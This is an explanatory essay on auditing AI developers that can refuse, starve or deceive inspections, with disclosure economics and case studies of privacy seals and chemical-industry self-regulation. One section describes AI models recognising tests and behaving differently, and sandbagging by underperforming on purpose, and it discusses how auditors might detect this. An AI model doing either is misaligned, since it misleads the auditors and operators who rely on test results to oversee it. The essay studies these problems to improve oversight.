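# Auditing AI when the operator or the system can refuse or evade inspection

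## How an audit can be refused, starved of evidence or deceived

An audit is an independent examination of a system or an organisation against stated claims or standards, ending in a conclusion that other people can rely on. In a financial audit, the best-known kind, outside accountants examine a company's books and tell the shareholders, who cannot read the books themselves, whether the published accounts are sound. Audits of artificial intelligence apply the same idea. For example, a company that trains a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants) might claim that the model will not help anyone break into a computer network, and someone with no stake in the company checks that claim.

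AI developers can mostly choose whether to be audited, whereas listed companies must submit their accounts to an auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed outside assessment of the most capable AI systems as of December 2025. It found that participation was voluntary and concentrated among a few developers, and that assessors depended on the companies' goodwill for access. Such a check is declinable, meaning that the operator can refuse all or part of it, either lawfully or in practice.

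### Who takes part, and what they do

The operator is the company or person that develops or runs the AI system and controls access to it. Once an audit is under way, auditors call it the auditee. The auditor gathers evidence and draws the conclusion. A regulator may write the standards, supervise the auditors or carry out the examination itself. The public relies on the result, including customers, insurers, investors and people who never use the product but would be harmed if it failed.

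Writers use the terms "external" and "third-party" auditor in nearly contradictory ways. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) uses "external" for an auditor the organisation hires and "third-party" for one it does not hire, such as a regulator or a journalist. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reserves "external" for people with no employment or contractual tie to the auditee. Its third-party auditors include ostensibly independent bodies that the company itself hires, such as the non-profit Facebook engaged to assess the human rights effects of its entry into Myanmar. Readers therefore can't tell from the phrase "third-party audit" in a press release whether the company hired the auditor. It is more useful to ask who picked the auditor, who pays, and whose permission the auditor needs.

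An evaluation measures some property of a model or an organisation, such as how many hacking exercises a model can solve. An inspection is an on-site examination of premises, machines or records, often by an official. An audit may use both, and adds a judgement based on the results, such as whether the company followed its own rule about when a model is safe to release. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) uses "auditing" to cover evaluation, inspection and monitoring, which suits its question of who should do the work. Separate terms are better for discussing refusal, because an operator can accept evaluations through its public website and still refuse to let an inspector in.

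### One audit, from request to report

Suppose a developer is close to releasing a new language model. An insurer that may cover the developer's liability wants an outside opinion on the claim that the model gives no serious help to someone planning a cyberattack.

The developer can refuse the audit, though it may then lose insurance coverage or pay more for it. It may also have a fair complaint about the price. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the lowest of their four levels of assurance costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000, though they call this estimate very uncertain.

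An operator that agrees to an audit can still reject auditors until it finds one it likes. A fee that does not depend on the findings only partly solves this problem, because the auditor may also want the next contract. Raji and colleagues list known failures of auditing in other fields, including auditors compromised because the auditee chose or paid them.

The next step is the contract, which in AI is usually bespoke and confidential. It determines much of what a reader of the final report would like to know, including which models are in scope. A developer rarely has just one model. It has earlier and later snapshots of the same model, research versions it never releases, preview versions for partners, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Our developer offers its public chatbot for audit but leaves out the version with fewer safeguards that its own engineers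 use to write code. Brundage and colleagues call the resulting mistake portfolio blindness. The finding about the chatbot can be true and still mislead anyone who takes it as a finding about the company. The contract also sets the dates, and a developer can offer ten days before launch to an auditor who asked for three months.

Stein and colleagues divide the audit proper into developing it, collecting evidence and judging the evidence. Collecting is where most of the haggling over access happens, and the field has three standard terms for how far in the auditor gets:

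- Black-box access lets the auditor send inputs to the model and read its outputs, and nothing more.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind each output or the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out on the way to an answer.
- White-box access opens the full internals of the model, including its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour.

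Cen and Alur compare the two ends of this range to ways of inspecting a car. An auditor with black-box access can crash-test it, and one with the weights can also examine every component. The terms are imprecise. Brundage and colleagues count training data as part of white-box access in their glossary, but their table of access levels puts it in a separate category, "outside-the-box", with source code and company documents. An operator could therefore promise white-box access in good faith and hand over no training data.

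To check the cyberattack claim, our auditor asks for a version of the model without safety training or filters. A filter that blocks a dangerous answer also hides whether the model could have produced one, and filters sometimes fail. The developer can refuse. The auditor also asks the company to promise not to keep the test questions or train on them, because training on them would make the results unreliable. According to Brundage and colleagues, companies often refuse this too. The auditor asks to interview the engineer who ran the company's internal hacking tests, and the company offers the head of policy instead. Without an embedded evaluator, meaning an outside assessor who works inside the developer with access similar to an employee's, the auditor learns about the company mostly from people the company has chosen.

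Sometimes the rules let a company withhold evidence from an audit. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use automated hiring tools to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor. Cen and Alur read the rules as allowing an employer to leave some historical data out of the audit, such as data from particular time periods, as long as it discloses the choice.

At the judging stage, the developer sees a draft. It can legitimately correct factual errors, but it can also use the review to press for a softer conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose putting the developer's objections and the auditor's replies in the final record.

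The last stage is publication, which the contract may leave to the developer. Raji and colleagues cite HireVue, a seller of hiring software, whose audit by the consultancy ORCAA gave rise to conflicting reports. They treat it as an example of how a company that mediates publication can manipulate the work of the consultants it hired. A nondisclosure agreement can also keep the findings from being published at all. Some redaction is legitimate, since a report on cyberattack skills may contain instructions nobody should print. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full text to the board and, in some cases, the regulator, and publishing a summary that the auditor certifies as fair. They also want the report to list what the auditor did not examine and why, including denial of access. Without that list, our insurer cannot tell whether the auditor cleared a model or never saw it.

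And a month after publication the developer changes the model, and can decline a retest.

### Four ways the audit can fail

The insurer is sure to notice only the first of those refusals. That is one reason to separate the ways an audit that can be refused goes wrong, since each leaves outsiders ignorant in a different way.

In the simplest case, the operator openly refuses all or part of the audit. Outsiders learn nothing about the system, but they know this and can decide how to interpret the refusal.

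Withholding means accepting the audit but keeping back systems, documents, people or findings. The auditor may know about the gap, as when they ask for a particular engineer and are sent someone else, or may not, as when the developer never mentions an internal coding model. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem: the auditor has to become confident that nothing material is missing, when even small acts, such as carrying a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, can have large consequences. Missing evidence does not prove an intention to hide it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes an industry where developers, working fast and on several projects at once, often regard documentation as optional, and where system logging is patchy. From missing logs alone, an auditor cannot tell whether a developer deleted the records of its test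 runs or never kept any.

An operator can also evade an audit by appearing to cooperate while showing the auditor behavior that differs from what happens in use. Our developer might tighten the filters on the auditor's account alone, or serve a more cautious model during the test. The report then contains a favorable finding that is false, which is worse for the insurer than no report. Such differences can also arise without any intent to deceive. Brundage and colleagues mention providers that switch to a weaker or compressed model without telling anyone when their servers are overloaded, and updates that arrive mid-test and invalidate the earlier results. Financial auditors distinguish error from fraud for this reason, and their record at catching fraud is weak. At the two lower levels of the scale Brundage and colleagues propose, the auditor does not try to rule out deliberate deception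 by the company.

An AI system can also evade an audit itself, which has no real counterpart in accounting. An auditor tests a few thousand inputs and draws a conclusion about the millions that users will send, which assumes that nothing about the test inputs sets them apart. If a model can tell that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behaves differently as a result, every test result may be accurate and the sample still a poor guide to how the model treats users. Deliberate underperformance on a test is called sandbagging. Cen and Alur, comparing audits of a hiring algorithm with audits of human recruiters, write that recruiters who know about the audit can misreport their preferences, while the results of black-box tests on an AI system "are guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". This is nearly right for any single input, because a fixed model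 in a fixed configuration responds to the same input with the same range of outputs, whoever sends it, but it does not hold for untested inputs if the model can recognise a test.

This case differs from the others in who knows the truth. When an operator refuses an audit, withholds evidence or stages the test, someone in the company has the missing fact or at least knows where it is. An outsider can try to put pressure on that person with a fine, a court order, a reward for whistleblowers or a signed statement that carries liability. When the model's behaviour changes under test, possibly nobody has the fact. The developer's own engineers ran similar tests and got the same reassuring scores. Their chief executive can sincerely sign a false statement, and an auditor with unlimited power to compel documents would get documents written by people who were honestly mistaken.

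A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms on tests, deceives its operator as well as the auditor, so an honest operator has every reason to help detect it. Brundage and colleagues ask auditors and companies to work together on finding sandbagging, and at their second level of assurance the auditor uses access to model internals to look for it. A developer that withholds the internals, even for unrelated reasons, removes one of the better means of detection. A developer can also configure a model to do badly on purpose. An auditor with only black-box access would see the same low score in each case and could not tell whether it was due to the company, the model or a lack of ability.

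### Good reasons to say no

How much an outsider should read into a refusal depends on how many blameless operators would have refused too. Quite a few might.

The usual objection to an audit is that it could expose trade secrets. Cen and Alur regard the training procedure as arguably the most valuable intellectual property behind a commercial AI product, and they quote a provision of the California Consumer Privacy Act saying that its section on risk assessments does not require a business to divulge trade secrets. An auditor who works for several competitors might also unintentionally carry ideas between them. Security is a related and perhaps stronger objection. Each additional person who holds a copy of the weights gives thieves another target, and Brundage and colleagues report that at least two leading AI companies have already had research secrets stolen.

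Some refusals have a legal basis. Logs of user conversations are personal data, and the European Union's data protection regulation requires the handling of such data, including in an audit, to be necessary and proportionate. Export controls may bar a foreign member of the audit team from seeing certain files.

Brundage and colleagues guess that an audit at their second level would cost $1 million or more, and that audits at higher levels would cost several million dollars a year. A large developer can absorb that, but a small one may not be able to. If only some companies take part, they also bear an expense that their competitors avoid.

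The auditor may also lack skill. Raji and colleagues note that the US standards agency NIST regularly tested commercial face recognition for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. It began to do so only after outside researchers had published on the problem, and then found Asian and African American people up to 100 times more likely to be misidentified than white men. Brundage and colleagues observe that red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, depends heavily on the testers' skill and often lacks rigour. They propose a programme to accredit auditors of frontier AI. A developer could reasonably fear that a poor audit will raise a false alarm or wrongly clear its product.

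An operator with something to hide will also give one of these reasons, so its response to a way round the stated objection is a better clue than the objection itself. Companies negotiating a merger already let outsiders study secret material in "clean rooms", closed environments whose readers take no part in competitive decisions. An auditor can work on the company's premises, using its machines. If the operator objects to a private firm seeing sensitive internals, a public body could do that part, as Stein and colleagues recommend for safety-critical tests at grey-box and white-box depth. If it objects to this auditor's competence, another auditor may be available. Black-box testing exposes no weights, code or training data, so trade secrecy is a weak reason to refuse it, though cost might be a stronger one.

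When a company refuses access "without adequate justification", Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, meaning they would assume the worst about the evidence they were denied. Financial auditing standards already provide for something similar. Disputes would go to arbitration, and they would arise often, since many of the justifications for refusing access are sound.

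## What a refusal reveals about the party that refuses

When a developer refuses an audit, the insurer still has to decide what to charge. It could treat the refusal as a sign of trouble, or ignore it and assume the developer is about average. A refusal usually reveals something, but less than the best-known economic theory on this choice predicts, because AI audits violate most of the theory's conditions. Under those conditions, a buyer should assume the worst of any seller who stays silent, and sellers who foresee this will nearly all disclose, a process economists call unravelling.

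### The unravelling argument

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxed apples. The seller knows how many apples are in a box, from 0 to 100, but the buyer can see only the box. The seller may print the exact number on the label, print something vague but true such as "at least three", or print nothing. The seller cannot get away with lying, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards and claim on a guarantee.

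Grossman argues that a box with no label must be empty. If it held three apples, the seller could have written "at least three" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a label that reads "at least six" means exactly six. Since the buyer always assumes the lowest number consistent with the label, the seller does best to print the true number.

The buyer can reason this way without any experience with the seller, and even if the seller has no competitors. Grossman chose the case most favourable to concealment, a monopolist who will never deal with the buyer again. So the argument can't be dismissed on the grounds that only a few companies build the most capable AI models, or that their products are too new to have a record.

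Jiang (2025) works through a numerical example in *Module 4*, a set of lecture slides from Duke University. Owners are selling firms whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If nobody discloses anything, buyers offer the average, 1/2, for every firm. Owners whose firms are worth more than that then prove it to get a higher price. The remaining firms are worth between 0 and 1/2, so buyers cut their offer to 1/4. Owners of firms worth between 1/4 and 1/2 then disclose, the offer drops to 1/8, and so on until everyone has disclosed.

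The result does not depend on the even spread. Call the value of the best silent firm v\*. Its owner must be indifferent between disclosing, which brings in v\*, and staying silent, which brings in the average value of all the silent firms:

v\* = E[v | v ≤ v\*]

The best member of a group equals the group's average only if all members are the same, which happens here only at v\* = 0.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, allows for more than one fact. In what he calls a persuasion game, an interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, chooses which evidence to show a decision-maker, such as a customer or a regulator. The salesman can withhold evidence but cannot falsify it. Milgrom proves that the salesman will reveal everything relevant to the purchase, provided the customer acts on whatever he reports. If the customer has resolved in advance to ignore him, the salesman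 has no reason to report anything useful. An insurer that charged audited and unaudited developers the same premium would be in the same position as that customer.

If the result held for AI audits, there would be little reason to make them compulsory. The safest developers would volunteer, the fairly safe would follow to avoid being confused with less safe ones, and refusing would identify the remaining developers as the least safe. Grossman drew this conclusion for product information that costs nothing to disclose, but warned readers to treat it with "extreme caution" where disclosure is costly.

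### When the argument fails

Cost is the simplest obstacle. Suppose an audit costs c, measured on the same 0-to-1 scale as quality. A developer at the cutoff quality v\* gets v\* − c if it accepts. If it refuses, outsiders value it at the average quality of developers below the cutoff, which is v\*/2 if quality is evenly spread. The two are equal when v\* = 2c, so only developers above 2c accept. That is 80% of developers at c = 0.1, 40% at c = 0.3, and none once c reaches 0.5.

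The same calculation shows how much a refusal should lower an outsider's estimate of a developer's quality. Before asking for an audit, the outsider would guess 0.5 for any developer. Developers that refuse have an average quality of exactly c, the burden of the audit, which includes the risk to trade secrets and model weights as well as the fee. When c is 0.1, a refusal should lower the guess to 0.1. When c is 0.3, the guess falls only to 0.3, and some of those refusing are better than the average developer. Refusing black-box testing that imposes little burden is therefore much worse news than refusing to open the weights to strangers.

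Some developers also have nothing to show. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without harming the business. One explanation is that outsiders cannot tell whether a silent manager has any information. The AI equivalent of a manager with no information is a developer that never ran the relevant tests or, like some of those Verma and colleagues describe, kept poor logs.

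Suppose outsiders know that 20% of developers are in this position, that these are of average quality, and that audits cost nothing. Let t be the quality below which a developer with evidence prefers to hide it. The silent group then consists of the 20% with nothing to show, who average 0.5, and the part of the other 80% that falls below t, who average t/2. A developer exactly at t must be indifferent between proving its quality and being taken for an average member of the silent group:

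t = (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8t × t/2) / (0.2 + 0.8t)

This simplifies to 4t² + 2t − 1 = 0, and the positive solution is about 0.31. So every developer below 0.31 that has evidence withholds it, and these developers make up about 55% of the silent group. As a result, outsiders rate the developers with honest excuses at 0.31, even though they average 0.5.

A few developers with honest excuses are enough to provide cover for others. If a share s of developers has nothing to show, developers below a cutoff of √s / (1 + √s) can hide. The cutoff is about 0.18 when s is 5% and 0.09 when s is 1%. In the model, developers lack evidence only through bad luck, but in practice a developer that expects an embarrassing result can decide not to run the test. It could then truthfully tell outsiders that it has nothing to show.

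A developer may also accept the audit but withhold part of the evidence. Milgrom's full-disclosure result assumes that the buyer can detect such withholding, in effect by verifying the statement "I have reported everything I know". He acknowledges that this assumption is extreme. He also considers a buyer who can take in only k of a larger number of pieces of evidence. The salesman shows the k best, and the buyer concludes that the others are no better than the worst one shown. That inference is sensible, but the buyer still does not know how bad the others are.

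To infer anything from withheld results, the buyer must also know that they exist. Suppose each run of a developer's test is equally likely to score anywhere between 0 and 1. If the developer runs the test once, it has a 10% chance of scoring above 0.9. If it runs the test twenty times and reports the best score, the chance is 88%. The reported score is genuine, but it will badly mislead an auditor who doesn't know about the other nineteen runs.

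Grossman similarly notes in a footnote that his theorem suits cases where a few specific facts matter, because the buyer can ask for them. It does not help a buyer who doesn't know what to ask, and he gives the example of a house with countless possible defects. An insurer that has never heard of a developer's internal coding model will not ask about it, and will draw no conclusion from the developer's silence.

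All of this assumes that whatever the developer discloses is true. Jiang distinguishes this case, verifiable disclosure, from cheap talk, where a manager can claim anything without penalty, and from costly misreporting, where the manager can distort the facts but incurs a penalty for doing so. An audit is supposed to turn cheap talk into verifiable disclosure. If the developer can give the auditor's account a more cautious model than customers get, the audit is a case of costly misreporting, and the developer's agreement to it no longer proves much.

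Unravelling also requires the silent party to know its own quality. If a model underperforms on tests without its developer's knowledge, the developer's willingness or refusal to be audited reveals little about that fault.

Where quality is too expensive to prove, Grossman suggests a warranty against something the buyer can observe, such as a car breaking down. Buyers again assume the worst about a seller who offers less than full cover. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to accept full liability for harm its model causes. But a large enough disaster would bankrupt the developer, leaving it unable to pay for all the harm. Grossman's basic model also assumes that customers cannot affect the chance of a breakdown, whereas users of a language model plainly can affect the chance of harm.

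### Audiences that do not notice silence

Even a developer with full knowledge, a cheap audit and no excuse for refusing it will stay silent if its audience does not treat silence as a bad sign. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in an experiment. Participants with private information chose whether to disclose it to others, who had to act on what they received. The senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information, at least without repeated feedback on their guesses.

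How much the senders withheld closely followed what they expected receivers to do, and on average their expectations were right. Because receivers were lenient, withholding was reasonable.

A small calculation shows how much a lenient audience can encourage silence. Suppose half the audience treats a silent developer as average, at 0.5, and the other half reasons correctly. The developer's reward depends on the mean of the two opinions. With free audits, the cutoff solves t = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × t/2, which gives t = 1/3, so a third of developers stay silent and are no worse off for it. If the audit costs 0.1, the cutoff rises to about 0.47 and just over half accept, compared with 80% when the whole audience reasons correctly.

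It is hard to know how well the experiment carries over to AI. Insurers, who price risk professionally, and large corporate customers with their own security staff should interpret silence better than participants in a simple game, but ordinary users probably will not. The point about feedback is more worrying, because people who misjudge a restaurant find out when they eat there, while someone who wrongly trusts an unaudited model to be useless for cyberattacks may get no feedback for years and then discover the mistake suddenly. A column on the economics site VoxEU concluded that policymakers should help customers interpret silence. For AI audits, they could simply publish a list of developers that were asked to undergo an audit and declined.

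### Whether a voluntary check attracts or repels bad actors

In the unravelling model a developer knows exactly what an audit would find. In practice good developers sometimes fail and bad ones sometimes pass, so the decision to join is a gamble. Let p be a developer's chance of passing, V the value to it of the seal (the right to advertise that it passed), c the cost of the audit and L the loss from failing. The developer joins if

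pV > c + (1 − p)L

or, rearranged, if p > (c + L) / (V + L).

Suppose the audit costs $1 million, the seal is worth $5 million, and a published failure costs $4 million in lost business. A developer should then join the audit only if its chance of passing is above 5/9, or about 56%. Suppose an honest developer has a 90% chance of passing. An adversarial developer, which knows its system falls short of its claims and intends to hide this, has a 30% chance. The honest developer gains $3.1 million on average by joining. The adversarial one would lose $2.3 million on average, so the strict check and public results keep it away.

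If the check is easy enough that the adversarial developer passes 90% of the time, that developer gains $3.1 million too, and joins. But an easy test alone lets everyone in. The scheme attracts bad actors disproportionately only if the seal is also worth less to honest developers, which is plausible. An honest developer with a good record and well-informed customers may gain almost nothing from a seal those customers know is easy to get, and it will not join if it values the seal at less than the $1 million fee. The adversarial developer has no better evidence to offer, and may be selling to people who do not look closely.

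In economics, adverse selection is a voluntary scheme's tendency to attract the parties it was meant to screen out. In the models of insurance markets that Milgrom cites, the people most likely to suffer a loss buy the most cover because they expect the insurer to pay them. A strict audit gives bad risks a reason to stay out, because they expect it to expose them. Whether a voluntary scheme attracts or deters the parties it was meant to screen out therefore depends on what they expect to happen if they join.

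Confidentiality can reverse the direction without any change to the test, because a strict audit with secret failures works much like a lax one with higher fees. If the contract allows the developer to keep a bad report secret, L falls to zero and the threshold falls to c/V, which is 20% in this example. The adversarial developer with a 30% chance of passing now gains $0.5 million on average from each attempt, and can go to another auditor when it fails. On average, it needs 3.3 attempts, at a total cost of about $3.3 million, to obtain a seal worth $5 million.

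Strictness can also drive away honest developers. If the auditors are unskilled and an honest developer has only a 50% chance of passing, it declines, because that is below the 56% threshold. An honest developer certain to pass would also decline if it put the risk to its secrets at more than $4 million on top of the fee.

### One hundred developers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much difference the direction makes. Imagine 100 developers, of which 10 are adversarial and 90 honest, so that a developer picked at random has a 10% chance of being adversarial. The rule gives the chance for one that joins:

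P(adversarial | joins) = (0.1 × a) / (0.1 × a + 0.9 × h)

Here a is the share of adversarial developers that join, and h is the share of honest developers that join. For developers that decline, 1 − a replaces a and 1 − h replaces h.

If 10 of 100 developers are adversarial and the rest are honest, 30% of the adversarial developers (3) and 80% of the honest ones (72) might join, leaving 7 adversarial and 18 honest developers who decline. If instead 90% of the adversarial developers (9) and 50% of the honest ones (45) join, 1 adversarial and 45 honest developers decline.

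| | Adversaries mostly opt out | Adversaries mostly opt in |
|---|---|---|
| Joiners | 75 | 54 |
| Adversarial share of joiners | 4% | 17% |
| Decliners | 25 | 46 |
| Adversarial share of decliners | 28% | 2% |

An insurer that treats refusal as a warning sign would be right if adversarial developers refuse more often than other developers. If they refuse less often, refusal would instead be a reassuring sign. If both kinds of developer joined at the same rate, the insurer would learn nothing from a refusal. These participation rates are only illustrative, and no rule for interpreting a refusal is safe without some idea of the real ones.

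Even when adversaries opt out, 18 of the 25 developers that decline are honest. A 28% chance that a developer that declined is adversarial justifies a higher premium or some pointed questions, but not a ban on all of them, which would punish 18 honest developers to catch seven adversarial ones.

Developers that join must still pass the test, which should screen out some adversaries. With a strict test that 90% of honest and 30% of adversarial joiners pass, the opt-out scheme awards about 66 seals, roughly one of them to an adversary. With an easy test that 95% of honest and 90% of adversarial joiners pass, the opt-in scheme awards about 51 seals, 16% of them to adversaries. A customer who chooses a developer at random has a 10% chance of picking an adversary. In that opt-in scheme, insisting on the seal raises the chance to 16%, and avoiding it lowers the chance to about 4%.

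An outsider can't tell from a list of participants which situation applies. Past schemes, such as the TRUSTe privacy seal for websites, and the terms of the audit offer some evidence. It helps to know how many applicants fail, whether the failures become public, and whether developers with good reputations think the seal is worth having.

### When developers are few and well known

Percentages like these make sense for a hundred small companies that the insurer knows little about, but only a handful of developers train the most capable models. If there are five, one changed decision moves the participation rate by 20 percentage points, and nobody can estimate separate rates for honest and adversarial developers from so few cases. The decisions are not independent either, and five companies that refuse on the same legal advice provide roughly as much evidence as one.

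Grossman's argument and Bayes' rule still apply to a single seller, but the outsider has to start from what it already knows about that company. In the opt-out example, an adversarial developer is 3.5 times as likely to decline as an honest one (70% against 20%). If an insurer had put the chance that a developer was adversarial at 2%, a refusal raises it to about 7%. If the insurer had put it at 30%, perhaps after an accident or complaints from former staff, the same refusal raises it to 60%. Two insurers with different starting estimates could therefore disagree sharply about the same refusal without either making a mistake.

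Outsiders can also check a well-known company's excuse. They can ask whether it ran the tests, offer another auditor, or propose an examination on the company's premises. This leaves fewer plausible excuses. In Dye's case, if the share of developers who can believably claim to have nothing to show fell from 20% to 5%, the cutoff for hiding would drop from 0.31 to 0.18.

Fame has the opposite effect when it raises the cost of failure. Suppose a failed audit would make headlines and cost a prominent developer $20 million instead of $4 million, while the value of the seal and the fee stay the same. The developer should join only if its chance of passing is above 84%. An honest developer with an 80% chance would have joined under the earlier figures but now declines.

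A large developer may also have little to gain from agreeing to an audit. Unravelling depends on buyers paying less for a silent seller's product, or buying elsewhere. If all the leading developers decline, or if a customer has built its business on one company's model, the customer may have no alternative, and can renew the contract even after drawing the correct inference from the refusal.

A party with a good reputation can even have reason to withhold good news. The economists Harbaugh and To (2005) examine cases where the audience has its own information about the sender. Among senders with good news, the worst have the strongest incentive to announce it, so an announcement can make the sender look worse. There are equilibria in which the sender withholds the news if mediocre senders can also obtain it, or if the audience already expects the sender to be good. Harbaugh and To tested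 these predictions by looking at which academics used "Dr" or "Professor" in voicemail greetings and course syllabuses.

By this reasoning, a respected AI developer might skip a basic audit that many weaker companies could pass, and its refusal would not be a bad sign. The explanation is much less convincing for a demanding audit that few could pass. Harbaugh and To also find that such a sender can benefit when a third party publishes its good news or a rule requires disclosure, because nobody can then suspect it of being too eager to share the news. A strong developer might therefore welcome a compulsory audit but decline a voluntary one.

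## Who joined voluntary checks in other industries

Whether bad operators join a voluntary check depends on how likely they are to pass and how much a failure would hurt them. It is hard to find out what they did in practice, because researchers need to know how good the refusers were, and the refusers did not let anyone inspect them. Researchers have measured this for websites and chemical plants using methods that needed nobody's consent. Britain's data protection regulator spent years offering companies free audits without such a measurement, and learned much less about the companies that refused.

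### Privacy seals for websites

TRUSTe and BBBOnline sold websites a privacy seal to display on their registration and checkout pages. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, asked whether sites with a seal were safer than sites without one. He measured safety with data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software entered a new email address in each web form and counted the messages that address received. It also installed downloads on virtual computers and scanned them for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

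He compared about half a million of the most visited sites, using a popularity ranking from a large US internet provider.

| | Sites | Untrustworthy, according to SiteAdvisor | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnline privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnline privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

The same counts show that 0.38% of untrustworthy sites held the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.17% of trustworthy ones, so untrustworthy sites were about 2.2 times as likely to have it. Almost 95% of TRUSTe's members were still trustworthy, so a visitor who saw the seal had reason to be slightly more careful but not to leave.

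Edelman controlled for each site's traffic and for whether its address ended in .com or .org, and the TRUSTe result held. A more serious worry is that TRUSTe's members tend to run complex sites, which have more ways to fail an automated test. He repeated the comparison using only sites that offered downloads or email sign-up forms. The estimated effect was still statistically significant but about half as large as in the raw comparison, so complexity probably explains some of the gap.

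BBBOnline's good result depends on its having three bad sites when the average rate would predict about seven, a difference that is not statistically significant. Among the complex sites, Edelman's table gives a negative coefficient for BBBOnline, which contradicts his text and may be a misprint. The most one can conclude is that TRUSTe showed clear signs of attracting bad sites and BBBOnline did not.

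TRUSTe and BBBOnline charged similar top annual fees, $7,999 and $7,000, so price does not explain the difference. TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves, while BBBOnline evaluated them in detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, a body that handles consumer complaints. TRUSTe also rarely punished members. Edelman cites a count of two revoked certificates in ten years, and TRUSTe concluded that none of 3,416 complaints since January 2003 required a member to change anything. But BBBOnline's careful checks made it slow. It had issued only 631 privacy certificates and had a backlog of applicants, and it closed the programme to newcomers after Edelman had drafted his paper.

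TRUSTe's membership also seems to have got worse over time. SiteAdvisor flagged none of the 28 sites that held the seal in January 1998, 1.8% of the 1,467 that held it in January 2000, and 3.4% of the 1,554 that held it in January 2006. Edelman could not observe how sites behaved in earlier years, so he assumed that the bad ones had always been bad. His explanation is that respectable founding members gave the seal a good reputation, which dubious sites could exploit until visitors noticed that the membership had changed. The membership of an AI audit scheme that starts with the most careful developers could worsen in the same way.

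TRUSTe (2006) answered an early version of Edelman's study. It claimed that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful site had to change something first. It also objected that SiteAdvisor did not test what the seal certified, which was that sites disclosed how they used personal data and gave people a choice. TRUSTe was right about this, and Edelman himself notes that a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and still qualify. His figures show that the seal was a poor guide to what visitors care about, but not that members broke TRUSTe's rules.

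TRUSTe had a weaker answer about the four offenders Edelman had named. It said that two had left the programme, that another had appeared on its member list because of a database error, and that the last would have to submit its software to a new certification scheme. Edelman responded in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that one of the departed companies had held the seal for more than 13 months, and that some of the mistaken listings had stayed up for at least 17 months.

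A leading AI developer would gain little from such a weak seal, but a small company selling a product built on someone else's model is much more like the sites that bought the TRUSTe seal.

 

### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

The American chemical industry launched Responsible Care in October 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Its trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made the programme a condition of membership. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Each company chose its own targets, graded its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The programme required no outside verification. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the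 association had never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, could compare members with non-members because US law requires all factories above a certain size to report their toxic releases. Their data covered 3,606 factories owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated normal releases for a factory of a given size in each narrow branch of the industry. They classed a factory as dirty for its kind if it released more than this estimate.

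Of the companies in the sample, 130 took part in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Large companies, well-known companies and companies that mainly made chemicals joined more often, presumably because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Companies that were dirtier than others in their branch also joined more often, as did companies in dirtier branches.

The 1990 figures are weak evidence that the programme itself attracted polluters. The first participants already belonged to the trade association, which also lobbied for them, so polluters may have joined the association for its lobbying. Companies that joined the programme between 1991 and 1996 are better evidence. They were also dirtier than those that stayed out, though the link between pollution and joining was weaker.

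Membership did not make companies improve faster. From 1990 to 1996, members cut their releases more slowly than non-members, relative to the norm for their branch. The difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, but this test had little power because few companies joined or left. After the programme's launch, the annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and only about 2 among members. King and Lenox are cautious about claiming that the programme held its members back, and more confident that it did not help them.

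Some of this could be an artefact, since members may have reported their releases more fully and so looked dirtier than they were. The models also explain only a small part of the variation in how fast companies improved. Releases across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, so the slower companies were improving too.

King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that the industry, after some resistance, added third-party verification to the programme and a system for disciplining companies that did not comply. He cites later research that found participants were more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. King co-wrote that research and credits his own earlier study with prompting the reforms, so an independent assessment would be stronger evidence.

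As with the chemical companies, an accident at one AI developer could bring regulation on all of them. Careful developers therefore have a reason to want a common standard, but careless ones also have a reason to join, since membership could hide their poor practices. Nobody could repeat King and Lenox's study on AI developers today, because it needed ten years of comparable figures from about 1,500 companies that were required to supply them.

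### Expulsion, and a regulator in the background

If the lack of penalties was the problem, programmes that expel members should attract better companies. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) summarises a test of this by Lenox and Jennifer Nash, who compared four trade association programmes using a sample of more than 4,000 US companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. More polluting companies tended to join at least one of the programmes, and cleaner companies tended to join another. The programmes that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members that did not comply, and the less successful ones had none.

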